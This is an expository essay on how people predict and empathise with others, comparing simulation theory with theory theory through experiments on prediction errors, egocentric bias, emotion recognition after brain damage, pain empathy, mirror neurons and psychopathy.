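Some machines can predict an agent by reusing their own decision-making mechanism, but this isn't the same as running the agent. For example, a chess program that has learned to choose strong moves can predict your move by computing what it would play in your position. This only works well if you choose moves the way the program does. If the program is much stronger than you, it may predict a move you would never find.

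A system with no prior mind can still do what the program does for Frank, even if it has never ordered a beer or wanted one. Someone can write Frank's steps into it, or training might produce them if following them gives better predictions than the alternatives. A process produced by training would be new, and might be used only to predict other people.

A trained network could also reuse such a process in the opposite direction. If developers first train it to predict people's decisions and then train it to carry out tasks, it might choose its own actions with the machinery it developed for prediction. Hurley's definition would then be hard to apply, because it would be unclear which function was primary.

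### Whether anything is felt

We can't tell from any of the four methods whether a predictor feels anything. The definitions concern what a state is about, what it leads to and how it came about. Resemblance in how two states feel may count, but according to *Simulation Theory*, Goldman doesn't require it. Davies reports that Goldman doesn't require simulation to be "introspectively vivid". Anna's imagined wish for a beer might feel much like a real one, or she might hardly notice it.

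Anna is also conscious whichever method she uses. If she borrowed the waiter's card, she would feel the card in her hand and perhaps some boredom, but those feelings wouldn't make reading the card a way of feeling what Frank feels.

Whether the program feels anything depends on a separate dispute about consciousness. Some philosophers think that a system organised in the right way would have feelings whatever it was made of. Others think that feelings require a living body or something specific to brains. Even philosophers who think organisation is enough could deny that the program feels anything, since it copies only how Frank compares values with prices and represents his enjoyment of the first beer as the number 9.

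The formula and the card don't follow Frank's steps, so we have even less reason to think that anything in them feels what Frank feels. But a system that used a formula to predict Frank could have feelings of its own for unrelated reasons, just as a mathematician does.

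## Perspective-taking: what mistakes about other people reveal

You can learn more about how someone predicts Frank's orders from their wrong answers than from their right ones. The program, the formula and the waiter's card all give three beers at €4, so a right answer doesn't show which one the person used. A waiter who is wrong at only one price probably has a misprint on his card, while someone whose answers are always one beer too high may be running the program from the wrong starting number.

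Psychologists have long used mistakes in this way. *Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) gives an example from physics. People draw the path an inner tube takes to the water after it leaves a spiral waterslide that ends a foot above the pool. Many draw a path that curves the same way as the slide, and almost nobody draws one that curves the opposite way. These people apparently have a false theory of motion, in which the slide gives the tube a tendency to keep turning. Saxe argues that if they had instead watched a toy tube on a model slide, their errors would have fallen evenly on both sides of the right answer.

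If you predict me by running your own decision mechanism off-line, your prediction should share that mechanism's quirks, including ones you have never heard of. In the same way, a model plane will shake in a wind tunnel at a certain speed whether or not the engineer has read about it. Your own knowledge, thirst and wishes may also bias the prediction, because the mechanism is already working with them. If you apply a theory instead, you should miss any quirk that the theory leaves out.

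Nichols, Stich and colleagues, in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, turned the point about quirks into a test. They call an ability "cognitively penetrable" if a person's knowledge or ignorance of a subject affects how well she performs. To test whether predicting behaviour is penetrable, you find a quirk that people have but don't know about, and ask them to predict the behaviour of someone who is about to show it. If they get it wrong, they are probably relying on a theory.

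### Choices people fail to foresee

In experiments by the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues, people took a short test and were told that they were unusually good or unusually bad at a certain task. About an hour later, the experimenters told them that the results were bogus. When asked how good they would be at the task, people still answered in line with those results.

Stich and Nichols described this experiment to students and asked them to predict the outcome, and most of their predictions were wrong. The students would probably have kept believing the bogus results themselves, so simulation should have given them the right answer. A theory theorist can explain the errors by saying that few people know about this effect, so it isn't part of their theory.

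The psychologist Paul Harris, who defends simulation theory, replied that the students had started with the wrong pretend inputs. The people in the experiment believed their results for an hour before they learned the truth. The students heard the whole story at once, so they never had the belief that was supposed to persist. Stich and Nichols then told the story in two stages to a handful of students, and most still got it wrong, though such an informal trial doesn't settle much.

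They put more weight on a 1973 experiment by Günter Bierbrauer, which re-enacted Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. In Milgram's study, an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and far more of them obeyed to the end than anyone expected. Bierbrauer's observers watched a word-for-word re-enactment of one person obeying to the end, then predicted what others would do. They greatly underestimated how many would obey, even when they had played the obedient person themselves. Playing that part should give a simulator close to the best input possible, although someone acting in a re-enactment knows that nobody is getting hurt and is under little real pressure.

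Stich and Nichols object more generally that a simulation theorist can use the wrong-inputs reply to explain away any failed prediction, because a pretend input always differs from a real one in some way. They add that if such small differences can spoil a simulation, it is puzzling that everyday predictions are usually right.

The complaint about testability is fair, and Harris answered it by specifying in advance which difference mattered. The puzzle is less serious, because in everyday life the predictor and the target are often in the same place and looking at the same things, so their inputs match without effort. Social psychologists also become famous for results that people failed to predict, so a collection of their best-known experiments will contain many cases where imagination fails and few where it works, whatever method people usually use.

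### Langer's lottery tickets

The most carefully argued test used a 1975 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer. She sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers, letting some choose their ticket and handing one to the others. When she later asked what they would sell their tickets for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Every ticket had the same chance of winning, and Langer concluded that choosing gives people an illusion of control.

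Nichols and Stich, with Alan Leslie and David Klein, repeated the experiment and also found that people who chose their ticket wanted more for it than those who didn't. They then showed other people from the same pool a videotape of the procedure, including the handing out of tickets, the grammar questions that filled the time afterwards, and the request for a selling price. These observers had to predict the price, and their predictions didn't show this difference.

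Anton Kuehberger, Josef Perner and two colleagues then ran four experiments and couldn't reproduce Langer's effect in any of them. They suggested that it depends on an unknown combination of circumstances, perhaps including how much the seller and buyer talk, and that the observers might not have noticed the relevant ones. They also suggested that seeing the other person on a screen might lead observers to rely on his behaviour instead of simulating him.

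Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, answered that the tape contained everything relevant. People can tell from very subtle cues whether a driver will let them merge, without knowing which cues they are using, so a method that fails with a full recording can't be the one they normally use. And if seeing someone stops us from simulating him, then we don't use simulation in most of our dealings with people, because we can usually see them.

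These are good replies to the suggestions about the videotape. But Nichols, Stich and Leslie also claim that it doesn't matter how hard the effect is to reproduce, because it occurred in their experiment and the observers failed to predict it. This is right only if choosing the ticket caused the difference. If the difference arose by chance in that sample, a perfect simulator would also have failed to predict it.

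Later evidence makes it doubtful that choosing creates an illusion of control. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, expected the effect to be robust and ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people either chose a number from 1 to 6 or received one at random, and could bet up to 50 cents on it. Both groups bet 21 cents on average. In another, both groups bet an average of 18 cents when all six numbers were equally likely to win. When some numbers were more likely to win than others, people who could choose bet 25 cents on average and the rest bet 20, so the bets could reflect a real advantage.

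The only hint of an illusion came when people estimated their chances as a percentage. With three identical boxes, one of which held a dollar, choosers' estimates for their own box averaged 35.6% and non-choosers' averaged 32.1%. Klusowski and colleagues explain this difference without assuming that choosing raised anyone's estimate. Suppose one person in ten believes from the start that the middle box is lucky and has a 60% chance. If she can choose, she takes that box, which raises the choosers' average from 33.3% to 36%. If she is given a box at random, two times in three she gets one of the others, which she gives only a 20% chance each, so the non-choosers' average stays at 33.3%. As this explanation implies, choosers' estimates for the box they thought most likely to win were no higher than non-choosers'.

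None of these experiments measured selling prices, so Langer's sellers may have behaved as she reported. Her tickets carried pictures of football players, letters or symbols, and people who chose their ticket may have liked it more. They may also have feared regretting the sale if a ticket they had picked went on to win. In either case, an observer would have needed a different pretend input from the one the illusion of control suggests, such as a favourite player or the prospect of regret.

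Neither Langer's lottery nor a similar test gives us much reason to reject simulation theory. The second test relies on the claim that people choosing among equally good objects prefer the one on the far right. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) found this preference only with one particular spatial arrangement. They also found that others could predict it correctly if they had adequate material for imagining the situation. This is encouraging for simulation theory, provided that the material's adequacy is judged independently of whether the predictions were correct.

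### Predicting one's own price

A more robust quirk is the endowment effect, the tendency to value an object more once you own it. Nichols, Stich and Leslie draw on an experiment by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler, who showed a university class a mug with the school's logo. About half the students imagined owning the mug and said how much money they would want for it. Then everyone received a mug and made the same choice for real.

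In one group, the students who had imagined owning the mug predicted an average selling price of $3.73, but asked for $5.40 once they had it. Making the prediction seems to have lowered the price they later asked for, because students who had made no prediction asked for $6.46. The $6.46 figure is therefore the better one to compare with the prediction, which was $2.73 too low.

These students were predicting their own behavior, so a simulation theorist can't blame their mistakes on a difference between two minds. The situation they had to imagine was also easy to understand. Nichols and colleagues argue that if people can't even pretend to own a mug they have just examined, their pretending must be so unreliable that it could hardly explain their everyday success at predicting behavior.

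A simulation theorist could answer that owning something changes how it would feel to give it up, and that imagining you own a mug doesn't produce this change. The students would then have run the right mechanism without the feeling that drives the price up. This is plausible, but it means conceding that a simulation can go wrong even when the predictor knows every relevant fact about the situation.

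Theory theorists explain this mistake by saying that everyday psychology contains nothing about the endowment effect. But they could explain any mistake by saying that people's theory is incomplete or wrong, so the explanation gains little support from fitting this one. To make a stronger case, they have to say what people's theory contains and show that the mistakes follow from it.

### Mistakes that simulation wouldn't produce

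Saxe looks for mistakes of this kind. One comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ted Ruffman, in which a child and an adult sit in front of two dishes of beads. The round dish contains red and green beads, and the square one contains only yellow. Both see someone move a hidden bead from the round dish into a bag, but only the child knows it is green. When asked what colour the adult thinks the bead is, four-year-olds overwhelmingly say red.

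The child knows the bead is green, but the adult doesn't know whether it is red or green. A child who simulated the adult successfully would say that the adult doesn't know, and a child who failed to set her own knowledge aside would say green. She would say red if she followed a rule that people who don't know something get it wrong. None of the children said yellow, so they weren't guessing wildly. Young children seemed to follow the same crude rule in the three-box version of the Maxi test.

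Younger children make a different mistake about how people find things out. In an experiment by Jean Burr and Barbara Hofer, one puppet could see an object but not touch it, because his hands were stuck in his back pockets. Another wore a blindfold and could only feel. Three-year-olds did no better than chance at saying whether a puppet could tell, for instance, that water was warm. The experimenters had encouraged the children to look or touch along with the puppets, so they had the relevant experience to draw on. Saxe attributes their mistakes to a belief that any contact with an object reveals everything about it.

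Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage. People took about as much credit for the good events as blame for the bad ones. But they expected their spouse to claim more of the good and less of the bad, and students who didn't know the couples expected this even more strongly. If people had predicted their spouse's answers from their own, they would have been right. They seem to have relied instead on the common belief that other people are self-serving.

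A simulation theorist could say that this belief entered as a pretend input, so each husband imagined being a wife who wants to look good. Saxe replies that the theorist must then explain why the inputs are wrong in just this way. If a belief about how minds work selects the inputs, the result is a mixture of simulation and theory. She accepts that such a mixture could explain all these errors, but it loses the simplicity that made pure simulation attractive.

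*Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* disputes this and offers simulationist explanations for both adults' overly generous or cynical expectations and children's errors on tasks like Maxi's. To explain the beads result, a simulationist would have to show how the child gets from "green" to "red" without using a rule about ignorance, which looks difficult. The couples result is nearly as hard to explain, because the predictions were less accurate than they would have been if the predictors had simply copied their own answers.

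However, Saxe's comparison with the waterslide is misleading in one respect. A model slide that is a little too slippery will send every toy tube too far. A simulation contaminated by the predictor's own state will likewise err consistently towards that state. So systematic mistakes don't by themselves count against simulation. The mistakes about the beads and the couples do, because they lead away from the predictor's own answer as well as from the truth.

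Saxe also rejects a rule of thumb from Nichols and Stich's later work, that accurate mindreading probably comes from simulation and inaccurate mindreading from something else. She argues that theories contain shortcuts because the shortcuts usually work, so a theory will be accurate most of the time. This seems right, so neither side can claim all accurate mindreading as evidence for its view.

### Mistakes that lean towards oneself

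Simulation theorists expect people to have trouble keeping their own mental states out of a simulation, or "quarantining" them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. They therefore predict that people will often make what psychologists call egocentric errors, attributing to others what they would think or want themselves.

In *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers* (2000), Leaf Van Boven, David Dunning and George Loewenstein studied how people misjudge each other when they trade. They gave mugs to some students, asked these owners for their selling price, and asked the other students what they would pay. Each side also estimated the other's price. Owners overestimated what buyers would pay, and buyers underestimated what owners would accept. Students who bid on a buyer's behalf tended to offer too little and lost money because owners turned them down.

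The endowment effect, which Nichols, Stich and Leslie used against simulation theory, also produces an error that simulation theorists expect. A student without a mug underestimates the price she would ask if she owned one, and she underestimates an actual owner's price in the same way. This parallel is ambiguous, because she might be predicting both prices from her own reaction or from a theory that omits the effect. The psychologist Daryl Bem noticed in the 1960s that people explaining their own behaviour often make the same mistakes as people who have only read about it. He concluded that everyone uses the same causal theory for themselves and for others.

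The effect of thirst on people's judgments of others is harder for a theory theorist to explain. In *Social Projection of Transient Drive States* (2003), Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people at a gym, some about to exercise and others just finished, to read about hikers lost in the woods without food or water. They then asked whether hunger or thirst would trouble the hikers more. People who had just exercised were more likely to say thirst. They were also more likely to say that thirst would trouble them more in the hikers' place, which seemed to explain their answers about the hikers.

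An hour on a treadmill doesn't teach people anything new about hikers, so if they relied only on a body of knowledge, they should have given the same answer before and after. A theory theorist can reply that thirsty people think about water more readily, so the part of their theory about thirst comes to mind first. But the theory theorist would still have to explain why predictions vary with the predictor's bodily state, while a simulation theorist would expect this.

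Egocentric errors also occur when people know that the other person is in a different position. Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr showed this in *Limits on Theory of Mind Use in Adults* (2003). A participant sat across a set of shelves from a "director", who told her which objects to move. Before the game, the participant hid an object, such as a roll of tape, in a paper bag, and knew that the director did not know what was in it. When the director asked her to move the tape, he could only have meant the cassette tape that they could both see. In nearly a third of such cases, participants moved the bag or started to, and most participants did so at least once.

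Any of the participants could have explained that the director didn't know about the roll of tape. Their mistake was failing to use this knowledge while working out what he meant. This fits simulation theory, since a person simulating the director could forget to set her own knowledge aside. But someone with a good theory of belief can also neglect to apply it when a word draws her attention to the object that fits the word best. The director task therefore shows how strongly people's own viewpoint affects them, but not much about how they overcome it.

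### The curse of knowledge

The tendency to overestimate what others know is called the curse of knowledge. Saxe concedes that simulation theorists can explain it easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it as the standard example of an egocentric error and cites a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom.

Birch and Bloom gave adults a harder version of the Maxi story. A girl, Vicki, puts her violin in one of four containers and leaves. While she is away, her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges the containers. Participants had to say how likely Vicki was to look in each one. Some knew which container now held the violin. If that container also stood in the spot where Vicki had left her violin, they rated her more likely to look there than did people who knew only that the violin had moved.

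This suggested that adults make a weaker form of the three-year-old's mistake. But Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt had difficulty reproducing the result. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (2014), they reported seven experiments and estimated the true effect at less than half the size Birch and Bloom found. A bias that small is weak support for the claim that adults work out beliefs like Vicki's by suppressing their own.

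The curse of knowledge may well still lead adults to overestimate what people know in other situations, such as when a teacher explains a subject she has known for years. But we can't assume that the same failure explains both the teacher's mistakes and the three-year-old's.

### When another person's view gets in the way

In the experiments so far, people's own view distorted their judgment of someone else's. In *Seeing It Their Way* (2010), Dana Samson, Ian Apperly and colleagues found that someone else's view can also interfere with people's judgment of what they themselves see. Participants looked at a picture of a room with red discs on its walls and a human figure in the middle, facing one wall. They had to say as quickly as possible whether a given number matched the number of discs they could see. They were slower and made more mistakes when the figure could see fewer discs, although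 they had no reason to pay attention to the figure.

Samson and colleagues concluded that people quickly work out what someone else can see, even when it doesn't help them. This would fit Apperly's proposal that an early, fast system tracks something simpler than belief.

Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Avatars and Arrows* (2014). They replaced the figure with an arrow, which can't see anything, and found similar interference. A figure that faces left may just draw attention to the discs on the left, which makes it harder to count them all. Other researchers have since used barriers or goggles to stop the figure from seeing the discs while keeping the direction cue. Their results conflict.

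Even if Samson and colleagues are right, the experiment doesn't favour simulation over theory. You can find out how many discs someone sees by imagining the view from where she stands, or by applying the rule that people see what is in front of them. Either method would give you a second number that could interfere with your own count.

### Trying to take someone's perspective

If people predict others by simulation but don't always do it carefully, then telling them to put themselves in the other person's place should help. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley tested this advice in 25 experiments, reported in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). Participants judged emotions from photographs of people's eyes, tried to tell real smiles from fake ones, and predicted the opinions and preferences of strangers and spouses. Some were told to take the other person's perspective.

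The instructions to take the other person's perspective didn't make people more accurate, and if anything made them slightly less so. People did follow the instructions, and their answers became less egocentric, but the new answers were no closer to the truth. Talking to the other person about the subject beforehand did help.

This counts against the advice, but less against simulation theory. The participants without instructions may already have been simulating, so the experiments can't compare people who simulate with people who don't. Both camps would also expect conversation to help. A husband predicting whether his wife would enjoy a film needs to know what she likes, and he doesn't learn this by imagining himself in her place more vividly. He needs this knowledge whether he uses it as a premise or as a pretend input.

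The finding also shows that being less egocentric doesn't always make people more accurate. If you and your spouse like the same films, your taste is an excellent guide to hers, and ignoring it discards useful information. For this reason, Gordon's simulators start from their own beliefs and desires. Their method will produce egocentric errors in unusual cases even if it is the best one available.

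### A theory can be egocentric too

A theory of mind can produce egocentric errors just as well as simulation can, though simulation theorists sometimes treat these errors as if only simulation could explain them. Someone's theory of mind could start from the assumption that other people believe and want the same things she does, unless she has evidence to the contrary. She would overestimate what others know, and a buyer with this theory would expect owners to value mugs as little as he does. Nichols and Stich's account includes such a default for beliefs. Leslie's default assumption that people's beliefs are true has a similar effect, because everyone thinks their own beliefs are true.

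To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the predictor's state and her knowledge independently. They could give mugs to half of a group of students, explain the endowment effect to half of those with mugs and half of those without, and then ask everyone to guess how much other owners will want for their mugs. If owning a mug improves the guesses of students who have not heard the explanation, then something other than general knowledge about owners affects their guesses. If the explanation improves the guesses of students without a mug, then knowledge about minds contributes too.

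This interpretation would still be open to doubt, because a student who owns a mug might notice how much she wants for it and treat that as evidence about owners in general, which a theory theorist would count as learning. The gym experiment partly avoids this problem because people who have just exercised have been thirsty many times and have little to learn from being thirsty again. It is therefore better evidence for simulation than any mistake about prices or beliefs, although it concerns a bodily feeling rather than a decision.

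## Empathy: whether understanding a feeling requires having it

The people at the gym used their own thirst to judge what lost hikers would feel. Goldman thinks that feelings provide the best evidence for simulation theory.

Suppose a friend bites into his sandwich and grimaces. You may recognise that he is disgusted. You may feel disgusted too, and put down your own sandwich. You may also care how he is, and fetch him a glass of water. People call all three responses empathy, but it is clearer to use "empathy" for recognising or sharing a feeling and "sympathy" for caring about the person, much as Yudkowsky does.

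People can recognise a feeling, share it or want to relieve it without doing the other two. A torturer may recognise exactly what his victim feels and have no wish to stop. Someone who shares another person's pain may do nothing about it. Bastiaansen, Thioux and Keysers (2009), reviewing the brain research in *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, separate personal distress, in which you catch someone's distress, from concern, the wish to help. The two develop at different ages. Distress can get in the way of helping, as *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* points out. Someone who feels faint at the sight of an injury may have to leave the room.

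Simulation theory is mainly about how we recognise other people's feelings. If we do it by having something like the feeling ourselves, then people who can't have a feeling should find it hard to recognise in others.

### Patients who lost a feeling

In 2003 Bruno Wicker and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched films of disgusted faces, and again while they inhaled foul smells. Part of the insula, a fold of cortex that helps represent the state of the body, was active both times. Evidence from brain damage suggests that people might also need the insula to recognise disgust, which the scans alone can't show. Bastiaansen and colleagues describe two patients whose brain damage included this region, one studied by Andrew Calder's team and the other by Ralph Adolphs's. Neither could feel disgust, and both had trouble recognising it in other people.

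Goldman and Chandra Sripada collected cases like these in 2005, found the same pairing for fear and anger, and argued that simulation explains it best. If you recognise disgust by feeling a little of it, you should lose the ability to recognise it when you lose the ability to feel it, whereas if you rely on knowledge about faces, you should still know what a wrinkled nose means.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with Huntington's disease have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it on faces, although they can see faces well enough and still know about disgust. This is what Goldman and Sripada would expect. But the same people can recognise someone's disgust from visual cues other than the face. The philosopher Luca Barlassina concluded that people use both simulation and theory to recognise disgust, so losing the feeling removes only one way of recognising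 it.

The evidence about fear has held up less well. It came mostly from a patient known as SM, who had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain and couldn't recognise fear in people's faces. Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues found in *Fear and the human amygdala* (1995) that damage on one side wasn't enough to cause this problem. Since many researchers thought the amygdala also produced the feeling of fear, SM seemed a clear case of someone who couldn't recognise a feeling because she couldn't have it.

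Ten years later, *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (Adolphs, Gosselin and colleagues, 2005) gave a simpler explanation. SM didn't look at people's eyes, and wide eyes are the main sign of fear in a face. When the experimenters told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear as well as other people did.

Other findings count against the original interpretation. Bastiaansen and colleagues report that SM could recognise fear from voices and posture, and that about half of the known patients with amygdala damage recognise fearful faces normally. It is also unclear whether such patients feel no fear. SM showed a normal range of emotion in company, and infant monkeys with amygdala damage grimaced and screamed more than other infants when they met another monkey. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett reviewed the case in *Seeing Fear* (2018). In the Martinos Center's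 *It's All in the Eyes*, she says that the amygdala "is not necessary to experience or perceive fear", though it probably contributes in some instances.

SM's recovery removes the best-known case from Goldman and Sripada's list, but it doesn't refute simulation theory. If she could feel fear without an amygdala, she might also have simulated it without one. Her recovery also raises the question of whether the other patients were taking in the information that anyone would need to recognize an emotion, whether or not they do so by simulation.

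The insula is also less specialised than the argument requires. It responds to other people's pain as well as their disgust, and one study found no significant difference in how strongly it responded to happy, fearful and disgusted faces. Damage to it might therefore impair a more general ability, such as sensing the state of one's own body, which people may rely on more for disgust than for other emotions.

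Outside these rare cases, feeling an emotion and recognising it still seem to be linked, but only loosely. *Associations between Feeling and Judging the Emotions of Happiness and Fear*, a large study of the general public, found that people who reported very weak experiences of fear or happiness were less accurate at recognising that emotion in faces. They might have had less to simulate with, or they might have learned less about the emotion while growing up. The second explanation suits a theory theorist, who can accept that having a feeling is a good way to learn about it. It fits Huntington's disease less well, because the disease usually begins in adulthood, after a person has had decades to learn what disgust looks like.

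### Copying a face

If people simulate emotions, seeing a face has to start the simulation. You might copy the expression slightly with your own face and then notice how you feel. People make tiny facial movements that match the expressions they see, even when a face appears too briefly for them to be aware of it.

However, people who copy expressions more are not clearly better at recognising emotions. People with Möbius syndrome, who are born with paralysed faces, can't copy expressions at all, and *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* concludes from their performance that nobody needs to copy an expression to recognise it. The study's reviewers pointed out that the Möbius group did worse overall than the comparison group. But the group also tended to do worse on other tasks, such as recognising emotion from speech, and some members had poor vision,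 which might explain the difference.

*Degenerate pathway for processing smile and other emotional expressions* raises two further objections. The tests used very intense expressions, which may have been too easy to reveal a slight problem, and people who have never been able to move their faces may have developed another way of reading expressions. Both objections are reasonable, but the second implies that being able to make an expression isn't strictly necessary for recognising it.

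A brain could also simulate an expression without moving the face. Bastiaansen and colleagues describe a study in which activity in an area involved in planning facial expressions helped to predict later activity in the insula, while activity in areas that directly move or sense the face did not. This could explain how someone with a paralysed face might still simulate expressions, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a simulation that doesn't move the face can be detected only with a brain scanner.

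Evidence from Parkinson's disease, which stiffens the face, fits a general link between making and recognising expressions better than a separate link for each emotion. *Facial Emotion Recognition and Expression in Parkinson's Disease* found that people who were better at making emotional expressions were also better at recognising them, whether or not they had the disease. But the link didn't hold for individual emotions, though it should if people recognise a happy face by making one.

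### Felt pain and observed pain

Pain is easier to study than most feelings because experimenters can produce it reliably. In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues scanned women's brains while showing them a symbol whenever their partners were receiving a painful shock. The women couldn't see their partners' faces, so they weren't responding to facial expressions. The symbol activated parts of the insula and anterior cingulate cortex that were also active when the women received a shock themselves. The response was stronger in those who scored higher on empathy questionnaires.

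Singer's team didn't find the same overlap in the areas that register where on the body a pain is and what it feels like. Their results suggested that people share the unpleasantness of someone else's pain rather than the sensation. However, about half of the later studies that Bastiaansen and colleagues reviewed found activity in the sensory areas. The results may differ because some studies showed participants a needle entering a hand, while others showed only a signal or a face.

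The overlap is also less informative than it looks. A scanner measures activity in cubes of brain, usually about three millimetres on each side. Each cube contains a great many neurons, so it can be active in two situations even when different neurons are active in each situation.

Anjali Krishnan and colleagues addressed this problem in 2016 by looking at patterns of activity across many cubes of brain tissue. They applied painful heat to people and also showed them photographs of injured hands and feet. One pattern tracked how much pain people felt from the heat, another tracked how much pain they thought the injuries would cause, and neither tracked both. This suggests that judging how much an injury would hurt isn't a weaker form of feeling pain.

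But photographs of strangers' hands may not move people as much as a shock to someone they love. Two patterns of brain activity can also differ overall and still have a part in common. In single-neuron recordings from the cingulate cortex, some neurons responded both to felt pain and to the sight of someone else in pain. These neurons might be part of a shared feeling, or they might signal something that both situations call for, such as getting ready to pull away.

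A better test is to change how much pain people feel and see whether their empathy changes too. Markus Rütgen and colleagues did this in 2015 by giving people a placebo they believed was a painkiller. It reduced both their own pain and their empathy for someone else's. The effect disappeared when people took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids, which normally dampen pain. Another group has reported that the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) also reduces empathy.

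This is stronger evidence than overlapping activity, but people who think they have taken a painkiller expect less pain, and that expectation might also affect how they judge other people's pain. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, a later study from the same laboratory, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) looked for an effect tied to a particular body part and didn't find one. This again suggests that what people share is not a copy of the bodily sensation.

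Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to remove the expectations. They gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another, at least a week apart, and told them that both pills were meant to improve the brain scan. Participants then received electric shocks and watched another person, secretly working with the experimenters, appear to receive them. They rated their own pain, the other person's pain, and how unpleasant it was to watch.

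Braunstein and colleagues expected all three ratings to rise because naltrexone blocks the body's natural painkillers. Instead, people on naltrexone rated their own pain as lower and found it less unpleasant to watch the other person's. These drops were modest, at 0.43 and 0.36 standard deviations of the change between sessions. Ratings of how much the other person was hurting fell by only 0.21, which could easily be chance.

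The study was too small to establish that naltrexone reduced sharing and left recognising intact, though that result would fit the distinction well. A direct test of whether the drug affected ratings of one's own pain more than ratings of the other person's also did not reach significance. The drug had no clear effect on how long people could keep a hand in cold water, and a technical fault made the scans unusable. Naltrexone might also have dulled unpleasant feelings in general. Braunstein and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier placebo studies all came from their own laboratory and have not been independently replicated.

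### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. If understanding a feeling required having it now or having had it before, these people would not understand pain at all.

In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues asked people with congenital insensitivity to pain to judge other people's pain. They judged the pain in faces about as well as people without the condition. But they tended to underestimate how much injuries hurt in films where they couldn't see or hear the victim's reaction. Patients with greater overall emotional empathy gave higher estimates.

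People who cannot feel pain evidently understand something about it. They know that it is bad, that people try to avoid it and how it shows on a face. But they have to learn which injuries hurt and how much, and they don't know about some that would make other people wince. A simulation theorist can reply that these people have felt fear, grief and nausea, and can use those feelings to simulate how unpleasant pain is. That is possible, but then the simulated state can be quite different from the target's.

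In a later scanning study, Danziger and colleagues found that seeing someone in pain activated the insula and the cingulate cortex in these patients much as it does in other people. The patients had never felt pain, so this activity can't have been a replay of it. It might reflect a general alarm at something bad happening, and that alarm could also be most of what Singer's couples shared.

### What mirror neurons add

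Some researchers have based a theory of empathy on mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok, the best-known critic, doubts that this firing produces understanding of the action. In 2009 he found the evidence from people with damage to the corresponding brain areas inconclusive at best. He and others think this understanding takes place in a brain region without mirror neurons.

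Experience also changes how the brain mirrors actions. Training as a dancer or pianist strengthens the brain's response to seeing others dance or play, and practice can almost reverse what the mirror system responds to. When people born without arms see a hand grasp an object, their brains activate the areas they would use to pick it up with a foot or the mouth. Mirroring seems to depend partly on what a person has learned to do, and to reflect an action's goal more than the exact movement.

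The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a deflationary explanation of mirror neurons in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). Any system that learns to describe the world efficiently will have a general representation of grasping that it uses no matter who is grasping, just as it represents a cup the same way wherever the cup is. A cell that is part of this representation will look like a mirror neuron. If this is right, a theory theorist can accept mirror neurons too, because applying the same concept of grasping, or of pain, to oneself and to others doesn't necessarily involve simulating anyone.

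### Understanding without being moved

Research on psychopathy is less clear-cut than the popular picture, in which a psychopath reads his victims perfectly and feels nothing. In that picture, psychopathy seems to show that people can understand others' feelings without caring about them.

People with psychopathic traits are somewhat worse than others at recognising fear in faces, bodies and voices, according to three meta-analyses cited in *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* The paper also reports that psychopathy reduces the experience of fear more than that of other emotions. People with these traits react less physically when they expect something unpleasant, and are slower to change their behaviour after a punishment. This looks like another paired deficit, in both feeling fear and recognising it.

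But this deficit, like SM's, may come from not looking at the eyes. *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes* links these traits to looking less at the eyes of emotional faces, and *Reflexive Gaze Shifts and Fear Recognition Deficits in Children with Callous-Unemotional Traits* raises the same possibility for children who show little guilt or concern for others. This can't be the whole explanation if the deficit extends to voices.

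In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues showed films of hands caressing, hurting or rejecting each other to offenders with psychopathy and to a comparison group. At first, the offenders showed less activity than the comparison group in brain areas that were also active when they were touched or hurt themselves. When the experimenters asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference became much smaller.

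The offenders could apparently produce most of the usual brain response when asked to empathise, but didn't produce it otherwise. This counts against the idea that they lack the capacity to share feelings. It doesn't show that they felt what the others felt, because the scans measured brain activity and the same regions are active in many tasks. It also doesn't show that trying to empathise made them kinder.

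Any difficulty they have recognizing fear is too limited to explain their indifference. Someone who often misses a frightened look can still learn that his victim is afraid, for instance when she tells him. Most people would then have some reason to stop, but it is hard to explain where that reason comes from.

### Whether caring comes free with prediction

Millidge thinks mammals get the beginnings of sympathy without evolving them separately. A brain receives reward directly from only a few things, such as food and warmth, but it has to judge many situations it has never been in. He argues that it therefore learns a reward model, which uses the brain's description of a situation to predict how rewarding it will be. The brain's description of your friend in pain is a lot like its description of you in pain, so the reward model may treat the two similarly and make your friend's pain seem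 bad to you, even if you originally cared only about your own.

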